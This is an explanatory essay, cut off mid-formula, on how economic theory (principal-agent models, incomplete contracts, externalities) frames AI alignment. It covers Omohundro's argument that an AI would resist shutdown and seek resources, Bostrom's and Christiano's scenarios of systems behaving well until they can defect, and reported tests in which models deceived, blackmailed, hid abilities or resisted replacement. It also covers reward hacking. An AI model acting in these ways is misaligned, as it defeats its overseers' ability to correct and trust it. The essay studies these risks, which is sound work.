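# Economic ideas in AI safety: principal-agent problems, incentives, mechanism design and growth theory

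## Which economic ideas did AI safety borrow, and how did they arrive?

AI safety research tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially harm their designers didn't intend. The field developed among computer scientists and philosophers, but much of its vocabulary comes from economics. Researchers describe a misbehaving AI as an agent with the wrong incentives, and treat the goals developers give it as a kind of contract. They use the economic theory of pollution to explain why companies underspend on safety, and some use models of economic growth to forecast the effects of AI. Some of these borrowings follow the original economic ideas more closely than others.

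### The economists' vocabulary

An explainer on controlling AI from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank, uses the example of a buyer who has no time to look for a house and hires somebody to view houses and bargain with sellers. Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The agent will not live in the house and cares mostly about the fee. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained, which economists call hidden action. If the agent knows that the roof leaks and doesn't tell the buyer, that is hidden information. The problem requires both a conflict of interest and a gap in what the buyer can see, because secrets do no harm if the agent wants exactly what the buyer wants, and a buyer who sees everything can pay for the right behaviour.

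The first best is the outcome that the principal and agent would reach if everything were visible and every agreement enforceable. A well-chosen contract can sometimes achieve it even without those conditions. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield describe one in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), in which the principal sells the whole project to the agent. Take a taxi owner who cannot watch the driver. An extra hour of driving brings in $30 of fares, and the driver would need $20 to make up for the tiredness, so the hour is worth driving. A driver who keeps half the fares would get only $15 and goes home, but one who rents the cab for a fixed daily fee keeps the full $30 and stays out. The owner can set the fee high enough to collect the gain. This only works if the driver can afford the fee and does not mind the risk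 of a slow day. Otherwise, the best available contract gives up some output, some of the owner's share, or both.

An agency rent is what an agent earns above the minimum it would have accepted to do the job. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson attributes these rents to what principals and rival agents cannot see, and he doubts that smarter agents necessarily extract more.

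Other terms describe what happens in larger groups. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. When everyone at a concert stands up, anyone who sits down sees nothing, so everyone keeps standing, although they would see just as well and be more comfortable if they all sat. An externality is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision, such as the sleep that neighbours lose because of a noisy bar. A public good, such as a street lamp, is something that everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Each resident does best by letting the others pay, so a voluntary collection will probably buy too few lamps.

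All of these depart from a benchmark that economists call the first welfare theorem, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield credit to Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu. The theorem assumes that people can trade everything, including future goods and the effects of their actions on third parties. It also assumes that trading costs nothing, that everyone has the same information and that nobody has market power. Under these conditions, voluntary trade leads to an outcome in which no one can gain without someone else losing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this as a result about alignment, since each person's self-interest ends up serving a common objective. But that objective weights people by what they owned at the start, so a society in which a few families own nearly everything can still satisfy the theorem. A second theorem adds that a society can reach any final distribution it chooses by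 first reallocating what people start with. No real economy meets the conditions. The noisy bar has no market in which to buy its neighbours' quiet, and the house buyer does not have the agent's information. Most work in economics studies such failures, and AI safety has borrowed far more from that work than from the theorem.

### Reward functions and alignment

In reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning, a system tries out actions and receives a numerical score from a rule called the reward function. A training algorithm then adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots, and chatbots that have already learned to predict text.

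Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people concerned value. The two can easily differ. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for the points it earned. The system learned to score well by circling around the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. Points were a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designers wanted.

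### Omohundro's rational machines

The borrowing began with the economics of individual choice, before anyone in the field made much of principals and agents. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented a paper called *The Basic AI Drives* at a conference on artificial general intelligence. It rests on the utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how desirable it is. A rational agent in the economic sense picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

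$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,U(s),$$

where $s$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P$ gives the agent's beliefs about how likely each one is and $U$ its preferences.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the expected-utility formula in the 1940s from axioms about rational preference. In the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro acknowledged that a machine with a messy design need not obey these axioms, so he argued instead from the losses that come from violating them. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. Someone with inconsistent beliefs about probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever the outcome. Markets and natural selection penalise only the weaknesses that rivals are exploiting. A machine able to rewrite itself could look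 for every possible weakness and remove it in advance, and according to the theorem, a machine with none left acts as an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro concluded that classical theory would be "a much better description of AI's than it is of people".

Omohundro predicted that self-improvement would produce a rational agent, rather than just assuming one for convenience. His company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), posted an abstract in which self-improving systems strive to "approximate rational economic behavior".

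As Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a robot that cares only about winning chess games wins none while it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even if no programmer gave it a wish to survive. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, because they would let it play more games. It has a reason to guard its utility function too, because a change would lead its future self to pursue something else, which is bad by its present standard.

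Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh criticised the argument in *AI prediction case study 5*. They accept that an AI could develop these drives, but say that further assumptions are needed to show that it very probably would. Fully calculating expected utility takes too much computation for any real machine, so the gains from becoming rational are only partial. People are inconsistent, yet they mostly lose small sums on things like extended warranties and do not go broke. An AI without a utility function might even judge it dangerous to adopt one, because a strict maximiser sacrifices whatever its function leaves out. Any sequence of choices also maximises some utility function if the function is complicated enough, so we can't predict that a maximiser will grab resources unless we also assume that its goals are fairly simple. They suggest using the model as economists use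 supply and demand curves, as a simplified case from which a designer must explain any departures. That seems the right way to use it, because the model identifies a pressure, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly that pressure acts on a given system.

### Bostrom's two agency problems

Omohundro's account hardly includes a principal, since the designer writes the goal and then plays no further part in the analysis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the relationship between principal and agent central. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. He asked how the sponsor of a project to create one could ensure that the result served the sponsor's goals, and he split this question in two.

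One part of the problem is that a sponsor, who might be a single investor or humanity as a whole, hires scientists and programmers who may not act in the sponsor's interest. Bostrom considered this an ordinary agency problem with ordinary remedies, such as background checks, software version control and several independent auditors. But he added that these remedies cost money and slow the work, so a team that thinks it is in a close race may skimp on them, possibly with catastrophic results.

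The other part, which he called the control problem, arises between the project and the machine it builds. He thought it needed new techniques because a standard remedy, probation, fails. Employers extend trust to a new hire as the record of good work grows, but a sufficiently capable AI could foresee the probation and behave well until it no longer had to. Legal and economic penalties also fail if the system has become powerful enough to ignore them.

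Bostrom did try out an incentive scheme, which shows how far ordinary economic reasoning can go. The AI's final goal is to receive secret number sequences, or tokens, which the project hands over at a steady rate and can destroy. The first token supplies 99% of all the utility the AI can ever obtain, the second 99% of what is left, and so on, so everything after the next token is always worth only 1% of the remaining utility. Suppose rebellion carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperation less than 1%. If the remaining utility is 1, rebellion yields at most 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.01, or about 0.980, even if the AI secures every later token. Cooperation yields about 0.990 if later tokens arrive as reliably as the next one, so the AI cooperates.

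The arithmetic is fine, but there are two weak points that an economist would look for. The AI may not trust its operators to keep paying, and the operators have to be able to tell whether its work is in their interest. The house buyer has the same difficulty, but with a far less clever agent.

Computer scientists soon took up the comparison in technical work. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), which models whether a robot will let a person turn it off, compares the human to the company and the robot to the employee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which models a robot trying to learn what a human values, draws the same parallel but notes that employees have their own desires, while an AI's goals come from its designers. On this account, misalignment arises only because the designers cannot write down the correct reward function. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield replied two years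 later that a conflict of interest returns as soon as training begins on a reward function that differs from what people want. The parallel is now routine. For example, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) introduces alignment as what economists would call a principal-agent problem.

### Accidents, side effects and externalities

Bostrom's book dealt with machines that did not exist. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out to show that one could study the same worries in ordinary machine learning, and thought talk of superintelligence was often a distraction from doing so. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design, and used a fictional office-cleaning robot to describe five research problems:

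- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** rewarded for seeing no mess, it shuts its eyes.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must tell a stray candy wrapper from a stray phone, although its owners have no time to check every decision.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
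- **Distributional shift:** habits that suited an office turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

The work on side effects is very close to economics. Amodei and colleagues write that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for avoiding "negative externalities", and that there is no need to prevent a side effect everybody likes. An economist would usually tax an externality. Their nearest equivalent is a penalty on changing the environment, which is hard to define. A robot penalised for any departure from the starting state will also stop other people from moving things. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box. A pollution tax at least starts from an estimate of the damage, whereas the robot's designer would have to estimate the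 damage from every possible side effect in advance, including those nobody thought of.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" identifies one cause of reward hacking as what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

Scalable oversight resembles the problem of costly monitoring, which any employer would recognise, but Amodei and colleagues approach it mainly as a shortage of data. The system is shown its true reward on only a fraction of its attempts and must learn to predict the rest from signals that are easier to obtain. In a footnote, they observe that when one program delegates to others, the subordinates may not serve its real goals, and they call the analogy intriguing. The last two problems owe little to the theory of incentives, though for distributional shift they recommend tools from econometrics, the statistical branch of economics,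 for models that describe only part of a situation. They also discuss "machine learning with contracts", but those contracts come from software engineering, where they specify how a program must behave. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield later recast the list in the language of economic contracts.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Amodei and colleagues listed fairness as a related problem outside their five, which roughly matches a division between two groups of researchers. "AI safety" researchers work on the control of capable systems and on catastrophic risk. "AI ethics" researchers study discrimination, accountability and other harms from systems already in use, and draw on critical theory and the social study of science. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1%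 of collaborations stayed within one group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade the 3,536 papers in their collection whose full text they could retrieve, and classed 95.4% of those as disengaged from the other field, though a paper can be classed this way just for not mentioning that field. Roytburg and Miller write that a safety researcher tends to diagnose a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher asks whose values and interests the objective represents. Ethics researchers ask similar questions about the companies that safety researchers model as principals or competitors, such as who owns the systems, whose labour goes into them and who has the power to decide what they are for.

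## Is a misaligned AI like an employee with the wrong incentives?

Since the 1970s, economists have worked out in detail what happens when an employer cannot watch an employee. If a misaligned AI is the same sort of problem, AI safety researchers could use those results to judge how much harm to expect and which remedies would help. Several researchers argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson in 2019 and 2020, and both sides assumed the economists' basic model.

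### The hidden-action model

The standard version comes from Bengt Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). An agent privately chooses how much effort $e$ to make. Effort and luck together produce a payoff $x$, which both sides can see. The principal promises a payment $s(x)$ that depends only on the payoff, because she cannot base it on effort she does not observe. Economists call this situation moral hazard. In the notation of Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), the principal picks a payment rule and a target effort to maximise what she expects to keep,

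$$E[x-s(x)\mid e],$$

subject to two constraints:

$$E[u(s(x))\mid e]-c(e)\;\ge\;\bar U$$

$$E[u(s(x))\mid e]-c(e)\;\ge\;E[u(s(x))\mid e']-c(e')\quad\text{for every other effort } e'.$$

Here $u$ is the agent's utility from money, $c(e)$ is the utility it loses by exerting effort $e$, and $\bar U$ is the utility it could get elsewhere. The participation constraint, at the top, requires the agent to want the job. The incentive constraint, below it, requires the agent, once hired, to prefer the effort level the principal wants.

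A fixed wage satisfies the participation constraint but gives the agent no reason to work. Pay that depends on results does, but it also exposes the agent to luck, and a risk-averse agent will want compensation for that. Holmström's example is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, the machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could see his effort, she would pay a flat wage. Because she can't, she pays more the longer the machine runs. With Holmström's numbers, the best such contract gets half the effort she would ask for if she could see it.

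The best contract treats the payoff as evidence of the agent's effort. It rewards results that are more likely if the agent worked and penalizes results that are more likely if it didn't. Any further signal therefore helps, however noisy, as long as it carries information about effort that the payoff does not.

### A worked example

Suppose a project pays 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if the agent idles. Work costs the agent 10. The agent does not mind risk, has no other offer and no savings, so the principal cannot fine it. Working raises the expected payoff from 40 to 80, which is well worth the 10 it costs. If the principal could see whether the agent worked, it would pay 10 for the work and keep 80 − 10 = 70 on average.

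She can't watch, so she offers a bonus $b$ for success. The agent works if

$$0.8b-10\ge 0.4b,\quad\text{that is, if } b\ge 25.$$

With a bonus of 25, the agent's expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20, which is twice the agent's cost of working. The extra 10 is the agency rent, and the principal expects to keep 60. If she offered no bonus, the agent would idle and she would expect only 40.

If the agent has to pay 10 up front for the job, it still prefers to work once it has paid, because it can't recover the fee either way. Its expected gain is now 20 − 10 − 10 = 0, so the rent vanishes and the principal has her 70 again. The rent therefore depends on both hidden action and the agent having nothing to lose.

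The principal can also lose without the agent gaining. Suppose an idle agent succeeded with probability 0.6. The principal would then have to offer a bonus of 50 to get the agent to work, which would leave her with an expected 40. She does better to pay nothing and expect 60, so the agent idles and earns no rent. If she could have supervised the agent's work, she would have expected 70. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls this kind of loss "agency failure" to distinguish it from rent.

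### Christiano's scenario and Hanson's reply

The argument began with *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He describes two ways people could lose control of the future without a malicious machine taking its creators by surprise.

Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A system can try thousands of ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works, but it can't use this method to find out whether electing Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we can pursue easily measured goals and how well we can pursue others. In his scenario, police forces would bring down complaints by suppressing them, and companies would raise profits by manipulating their customers. For a while, people would fix the worst problems and would really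 be getting richer. He compares this early stage to corporate lobbying and to principal-agent problems in human institutions.

The other way is through systems that seek influence. Training searches through many possible systems and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would score well too, because doing so would help it gain influence. Testing for good behaviour might then just select systems that appear to behave well. These systems would make themselves useful until some crisis, perhaps a war or a serious cyberattack, caused so many automated systems to fail together that people could not recover. After that, they would gain nothing by cooperating. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. He is somewhat reassured that training modifies systems gradually,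 so a system might have roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

Hanson replied that economists had studied agency at length and had found nothing like this. He expects rents and failures to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work delegated. He read Christiano's argument as requiring losses to grow faster than gains until people are worse off than before. Economists have found that delegation gets harder when results are noisier, when the parties are less patient, and when agents are hard to replace or can coordinate with one another, but not that it gets harder when agents are smarter. Most models already assume a perfectly rational agent, and the rents in them are usually modest. Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch looking for someone to run the kingdom, and suspects that the child would do better with abler candidates.

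The agent in the worked example fits this description. It calculates perfectly and earns a rent of only 10. But it has just two options, working and idling, and the principal knows both. Suppose it can also forge a report of success at a cost of 5. Forging guarantees it the bonus of 25 and nets it 20, so it forges, and the principal pays 25 for nothing. The agent is no more rational than before, but it has an option the principal didn't think of, and much of the worry about very capable AI is about such options.

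### Armstrong's deposed monarchs

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson with *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019). He compares Hanson's child monarch to Edward V of England, whose protector, Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed, and to the ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, whose main administrator removed him after 36 days. Armstrong thinks Hanson found modest losses because he considered economics, where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour, and left out politics, where they often don't. In the worked example, a bonus of 25 would not deter an agent strong enough to keep the whole 100.

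One commenter objected that a list of deposed child rulers proves little without a comparison to adult rulers, which Armstrong did not offer. If advisers depose adults just as often, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser doesn't explain the depositions.

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011), an earlier paper, offers better support. It models a dictator's choice of deputy as a principal-agent game. A competent vizier is better at telling potential plotters apart, which makes him a riskier subordinate, so weak rulers hire mediocre but loyal ones. Incentive schemes have limited use because a ruler can punish treason only if he survives it. So in at least one model of agency, abler agents are more dangerous, and punishment is uncertain in just the way Armstrong had in mind. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach has since described work with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja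 on a model in which the agent can try to become the principal through a coup.

### Losses outside the contract

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario involved enormous rents, and he said the rents would be of ordinary size. The main loss would come later, when AI systems used the wealth and influence they had built up. Similarly, if an employee buys a gun with her wages and shoots her employer, the harm isn't an agency rent. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, since Christiano had written that proxies would increasingly diverge from what people want, which sounded like people getting poorer. On Christiano's clarified account, people could be richer than ever and still lose most of their say over the future.

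They also looked at a scenario they associated with Bostrom, in which a machine does something catastrophic that its makers never foresaw. Nearly all agency models rule this out because they assume the principal knows everything the agent can do. A modeller can add an unforeseen action, but economists they consulted thought the conclusion then follows almost directly from that assumption. The forged report example has the same weakness. The principal's loss follows once the modeller adds the forgery, but the model can't show whether a real system would have that option.

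Christiano's scenario involves agents that can outthink the people they work for. Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, asked several contract theorists, and found two. They also called the existing models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can reverse the results. Holmström's statistical rule can lead to an odd contract. Suppose an idle agent gets a middling result 80% of the time, a very good one 10% of the time and a very bad one 10% of the time, while a hard-working agent gets each of the three equally often. A middling result is then evidence of idling, so the best contract pays the same for a very bad result as for a very good one, and less for a middling one.

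They were less worried about enforcement than Armstrong was. They argued that if people could not hold AI systems to their contracts, they would soon notice and stop using the systems. This argument works for failures that show up early, but it has little force for systems that behave well until nobody can stop them, which is the case Christiano described.

### Where the rents come from

Carlier and Davidson wrote that diverging interests and imperfect monitoring give agents some rents. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked why, since agents who compete for a job should underbid each other until nobody earns anything extra. He pointed to a textbook model in which agents' effort is hidden but they earn no rents. Carlier and Davidson changed the sentence to say that AI agents *could* get rents, and replied that only something close to perfect competition would remove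 them.

In the worked example, underbidding can't push the bonus below 25. If a rival offered to do the job for a bonus of 20, it would expect 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 from working and 8 from idling, so it would idle once hired, and the principal should turn it down. Competition could remove the rent if candidates paid up front for the job, but these candidates have no money. *Moral Hazard*, a survey by Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), shows more generally that, under the usual assumptions about utility, an agent earns rents only if its pay has a minimum. With a minimum, it may earn them, especially if its other opportunities are poor. Hidden information is a separate source of rent, because an agent who knows that a job is easy can charge as if it were hard.

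An AI that owns nothing resembles the agent whom nobody can fine, so it might earn rents, but these could go to its owner. Hanson has pointed out that most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to their owners. Carlier and Davidson expected competition to limit rents because AI systems are cheap to copy, but in the example each new copy would need the same bonus of 25. Copies would help more by providing information. If several do the same job side by side, the principal can tell bad luck from idling, provided they don't coordinate their stories.

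### The burden of proof

Hanson complained that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his view. He said he had argued that people who think AI is radically different from everything economists have studied should have to make the case for it, not that the literature was strong evidence. He wrote that critics can call any theory's assumptions debatable, and that supply and demand is useful even though its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions. Real employers also fail to foresee what their employees will do, he argued, so critics who think this matters so much should build models of it. He added that models with a limited principal and a perfectly rational agent already existed and showed no huge rents. When someone asked for references, he linked three papers, but the questioner reported that each one treated either only the agent as limited or both sides as equally limited.

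Hanson is right that no general result shows rents growing with an agent's intelligence, and that anyone who predicts disaster from delegation should explain how it would happen. But the lack of alarming results in the literature is weak evidence, because hardly anyone had modelled a principal whose agent outmatches her. Armstrong is right about how much depends on enforcement. Christiano's scenario survives Hanson's objection, but only because the loss falls outside the contract, which agency theory doesn't cover, so the theory can't support the scenario either. Whether the scenario happens depends on what training produces and whether institutions keep working, and we can't work out either from a model of bonuses.

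### Preferences that come from training

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that an employee arrives with preferences, such as a liking for money and a dislike of effort, and a contract makes work worthwhile without changing them. A reward function, in contrast, produces a score that the training algorithm uses only to change the AI system itself. The system isn't paid anything. It is hard to say what would correspond to the agent's effort cost of 10, or to the value the agent places on a bonus.

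Developers can therefore shape what the agent wants, which employers can't do. One reply to Armstrong's point about enforcement was that an AI's motivations *are* the contract, so the contract needs no court to enforce it. But developers can't specify everything they want, which is the problem of incomplete contracts, and they can't be sure which motivations they have produced. Holmström's principal knows the agent's utility function and uses it to work out the figure of 25. If work actually cost the agent 20, it would accept her offer and idle. She would expect to keep 30, less than the 40 she would get by offering no bonus. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) criticises the classic models of delegation on these grounds, and examines when delegation still makes sense if the principal is unsure of both the AI's alignment and its ability.

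*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that incentive schemes work by harnessing self-interest, which an AI arguably doesn't have, and that giving it some might make alignment worse. The problem with human agents is motivation, but AI agents often lack competence instead. The difficulty may also lie with the principal. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) starts from the possibility that AI agents go wrong because people can't put their preferences into words. It compares written instructions with people's past choices as ways of conveying their attitude to risk.

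Still, a trained system can behave as if it had interests of its own. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that AI systems take on goals from several sources, some of them contradictory, and that some systems have used blackmail or hidden their abilities to avoid doing what a user wanted. A customer who uses a model that another company trained has to take the model's dispositions as given, much as an employer does with an employee's. Money may also be at stake. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses an agent that bills for computing effort the customer can't see, and works out the contract terms at which the agent would switch from one underlying model to another. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models respond to promised rewards and penalties as employees do.

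### When the supervisor is also an AI

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply the theory to systems in which one language model hands out subtasks to others and combines their answers. They find three sources of hidden information. A sub-agent has seen material that its supervisor hasn't, because each model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Nobody can reliably work out from a model's parameters what it will do. And a sub-agent may not reveal its reasoning, or may give an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Asking to see everything may be impractical, because a human might need longer to check the work than to do it, and an AI supervisor couldn't take in that much text. Partial records are still useful, by Holmström's result about noisy signals, if they don't take too much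 effort to read.

Rauba and colleagues' evidence that goals also conflict comes largely from simulated tests in which models deceived people or resisted replacement. They sort this behaviour, which AI researchers call scheming, into the economists' two categories. An AI that is already secretly working against its principal is a case of hidden action, and the remedy is better monitoring or rewards tied to outcomes. An AI that behaves well to gain trust it means to exploit later is hiding what type of agent it is, like a dealer who conceals a used car's faults. The remedy is to screen the AI before anyone relies on it.

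They admit that nobody has clearly defined what a contract with an AI would be, and suggest treating the AI's public release as the moment the contract is signed. They are less careful about rationality, arguing that language models are natural utility maximisers because developers train them to optimise objective functions. But a system that training has selected for high scores need not pursue those scores, or anything else, consistently.

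Screening may be harder with AIs than with insurance customers. An insurer can offer drivers a cheap policy with a large deductible and an expensive one with a small deductible. Careful drivers tend to choose the cheap policy because they expect fewer accidents, so their choice helps the insurer identify them. But an aligned AI and a deceptive one that wants to be released would both give the answers that get them released. To tell them apart, a tester needs to offer a choice that the two would make differently and that the deceptive one does not recognise as a test.

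## Why can no reward function say everything we want?

Economists use the term "complete contingent contract" for a contract that lists every situation that could arise and every action an employee could take in it, and sets a reward or penalty for each. If a court or somebody else with enough power enforced such a contract, the employer wouldn't have to worry about the employee's other interests. A reward function resembles a complete contract because it scores whatever the system does in any situation, but many of those scores can be wrong. Economists and lawyers have spent decades working out why people can't write complete contracts, and most of their reasons apply to reward functions too.

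### Gaps in contracts and rewards

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract is incomplete, because neither side means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Perhaps they never thought of hurricanes, or decided that the clause wasn't worth paying a lawyer to write. Other clauses would be useless because no court could apply them. Buyer and farmer may both know that this year's peas taste worse than last year's, but if neither can prove it to a judge, they will only argue over a price that depends on taste. Economists call such facts non-contractible.

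People also leave gaps on purpose. If they expect to know more next month, they can agree on the basics now and renegotiate later, or leave the open points to a judge who will know what happened. Sometimes one side keeps quiet for its own advantage. Suppose the buyer is a caterer who will lose a $10,000 wedding if the peas are late. If the caterer asked for a lateness clause, the farmer would learn this and charge more, so the caterer may say nothing and accept the risk of a late delivery.

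Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find AI counterparts for nearly all of this. Designers fail to imagine some circumstances and decide that others aren't worth the engineering time. A reward function may need something that nobody yet knows how to make a system learn, much as a contract may need a fact that no court can verify. Releasing a system now and correcting its rewards later resembles planned renegotiation, except that the system may do harm in the meantime.

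Strategic silence applies less well to reward functions, because a machine doesn't bargain over them. But designers do sometimes withhold information from a system, because some classifiers cope better with new data if the training method hides which data set each example came from. A more advanced system might withhold information from its designers if it predicted that they would use the information to change its rewards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should look for the best incomplete reward function they can write.

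### What an omission can cost

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) works out how bad an incomplete reward function can be. A state of the world $s=(s_1,\dots,s_L)$ has $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so states must satisfy $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. When $C(s)=0$, an AI system can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Its reward function depends on only $J<L$ of these attributes, and the system raises its reward as high as it can.

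Their example is a company that ranks posts for its users. It cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two attributes at 7, which uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100). Total utility is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement, utility rises until it reaches 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The reward is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The reward has then risen from 2 to 14.1, but utility has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value of 16.

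The damage stops there only because, in this example, pushing diversity below zero would free no more resources. The main theorem covers worlds where neglected attributes can fall much further. It requires that, for every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means roughly that any big enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, whichever attributes the designer rewards, utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, provided some omitted attribute has enough room to fall. They also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without the condition. With some further technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute adds less and less utility for its cost as there is more of it.

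Robin Hanson had told critics of agency theory to build models of principals who fail to foresee what their agents will do, and this is close to such a model. The principal can end up worse off than if she had never built the system, even if the system is neither malicious nor especially clever. But the result depends on the system optimising without limit, and it doesn't establish how soon the turning point comes. A system that stops early can leave her clearly better off, as in the rise from 16 to 20.

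Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is for the system to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen reward would be a real gain. But somebody has to work out what to hold constant, which is close to writing the list that the designers couldn't write.

The other remedy is to keep revising the reward function. At regular intervals, the designer rewards whichever attributes would currently add the most utility for the resources they use. For the ranking system, that means rewarding revenue and engagement at first and stopping when all four attributes reach 5. This is guaranteed to help only if the system lowers unrewarded attributes only as far as it must to raise the rewarded ones, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and lets them change its rewards.

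### Who decides what the contract left open?

When a contract between people doesn't cover a situation, somebody has to decide what happens. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on an answer the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave in 1986. The owner of an asset decides how to use it in every circumstance the contract does not cover. This right, called residual control, affects what people do long before such a circumstance arises.

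A baker could spend 30 developing a new bread that would earn 50, but only in one particular oven. Nobody can describe the bread in advance, so no contract can cover it. If somebody else owns the oven, he can refuse to let her use it until she shares the earnings. If they would split the 50 evenly, she would get 25, less than the 30 she would spend, so she doesn't develop the bread. If she owns the oven, she keeps the 50 and goes ahead. But then a technician who could improve the oven would face the same problem with her. Grossman and Hart's rule is to give ownership to the party whose decisions, among those a contract can't cover, add more to the joint profit.

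Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that owning an asset amounts to having a particular reward function, the profit from using it. So a company training a system to tag photographs might also reward it for the wider effects of its tags, such as advertising revenue, staff retention and the absence of bad press. Google's software once tagged Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all three. This reward covers more than tagging accuracy, but it is still a proxy, and company profits leave out much that people value.

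Grossman and Hart's argument for giving the agent control is weaker for AI. The baker needs the oven because otherwise she would not invest, but a system trained to do a task doesn't ordinarily withhold effort because its developer will take the proceeds. The remaining questions are who would decide better and whether the other side will respect the decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to put one's decision into effect. A person with an off switch has formal authority over a machine. To have real authority, she must also know enough to use the switch, and the machine must not interfere with it.

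Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if it only does well by its own reward function while leaving people worse off, as the ranking system does. A strongly strategic system could also rewrite its rewards, alter its hardware or manipulate people. To change its reward function, its developers might have to offer it more, as measured by the old function, than it could get by resisting the change. People who hold favourable contracts similarly demand compensation before they give them up. The original reward function would then determine how much the developers had to offer for every later correction.

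### The off-switch game

A machine that was unsure of its goal might not need buying out. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. It aims to do what is good for her but is uncertain what that is. Suppose it thinks the action is worth +1 or −1 to her with equal chance. Acting yields 0 on average, and so does switching itself off. If it waits, and she knows the true value, she allows a good action and stops a bad one, which yields

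$$\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0=0.5.$$

Her veto is valuable to the robot because it carries information. If she always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, though the benefit shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

Real people make mistakes. Let the robot believe that the action is good with probability $p$, at least one half, and let the human judge correctly with probability $q$. The expected values are then

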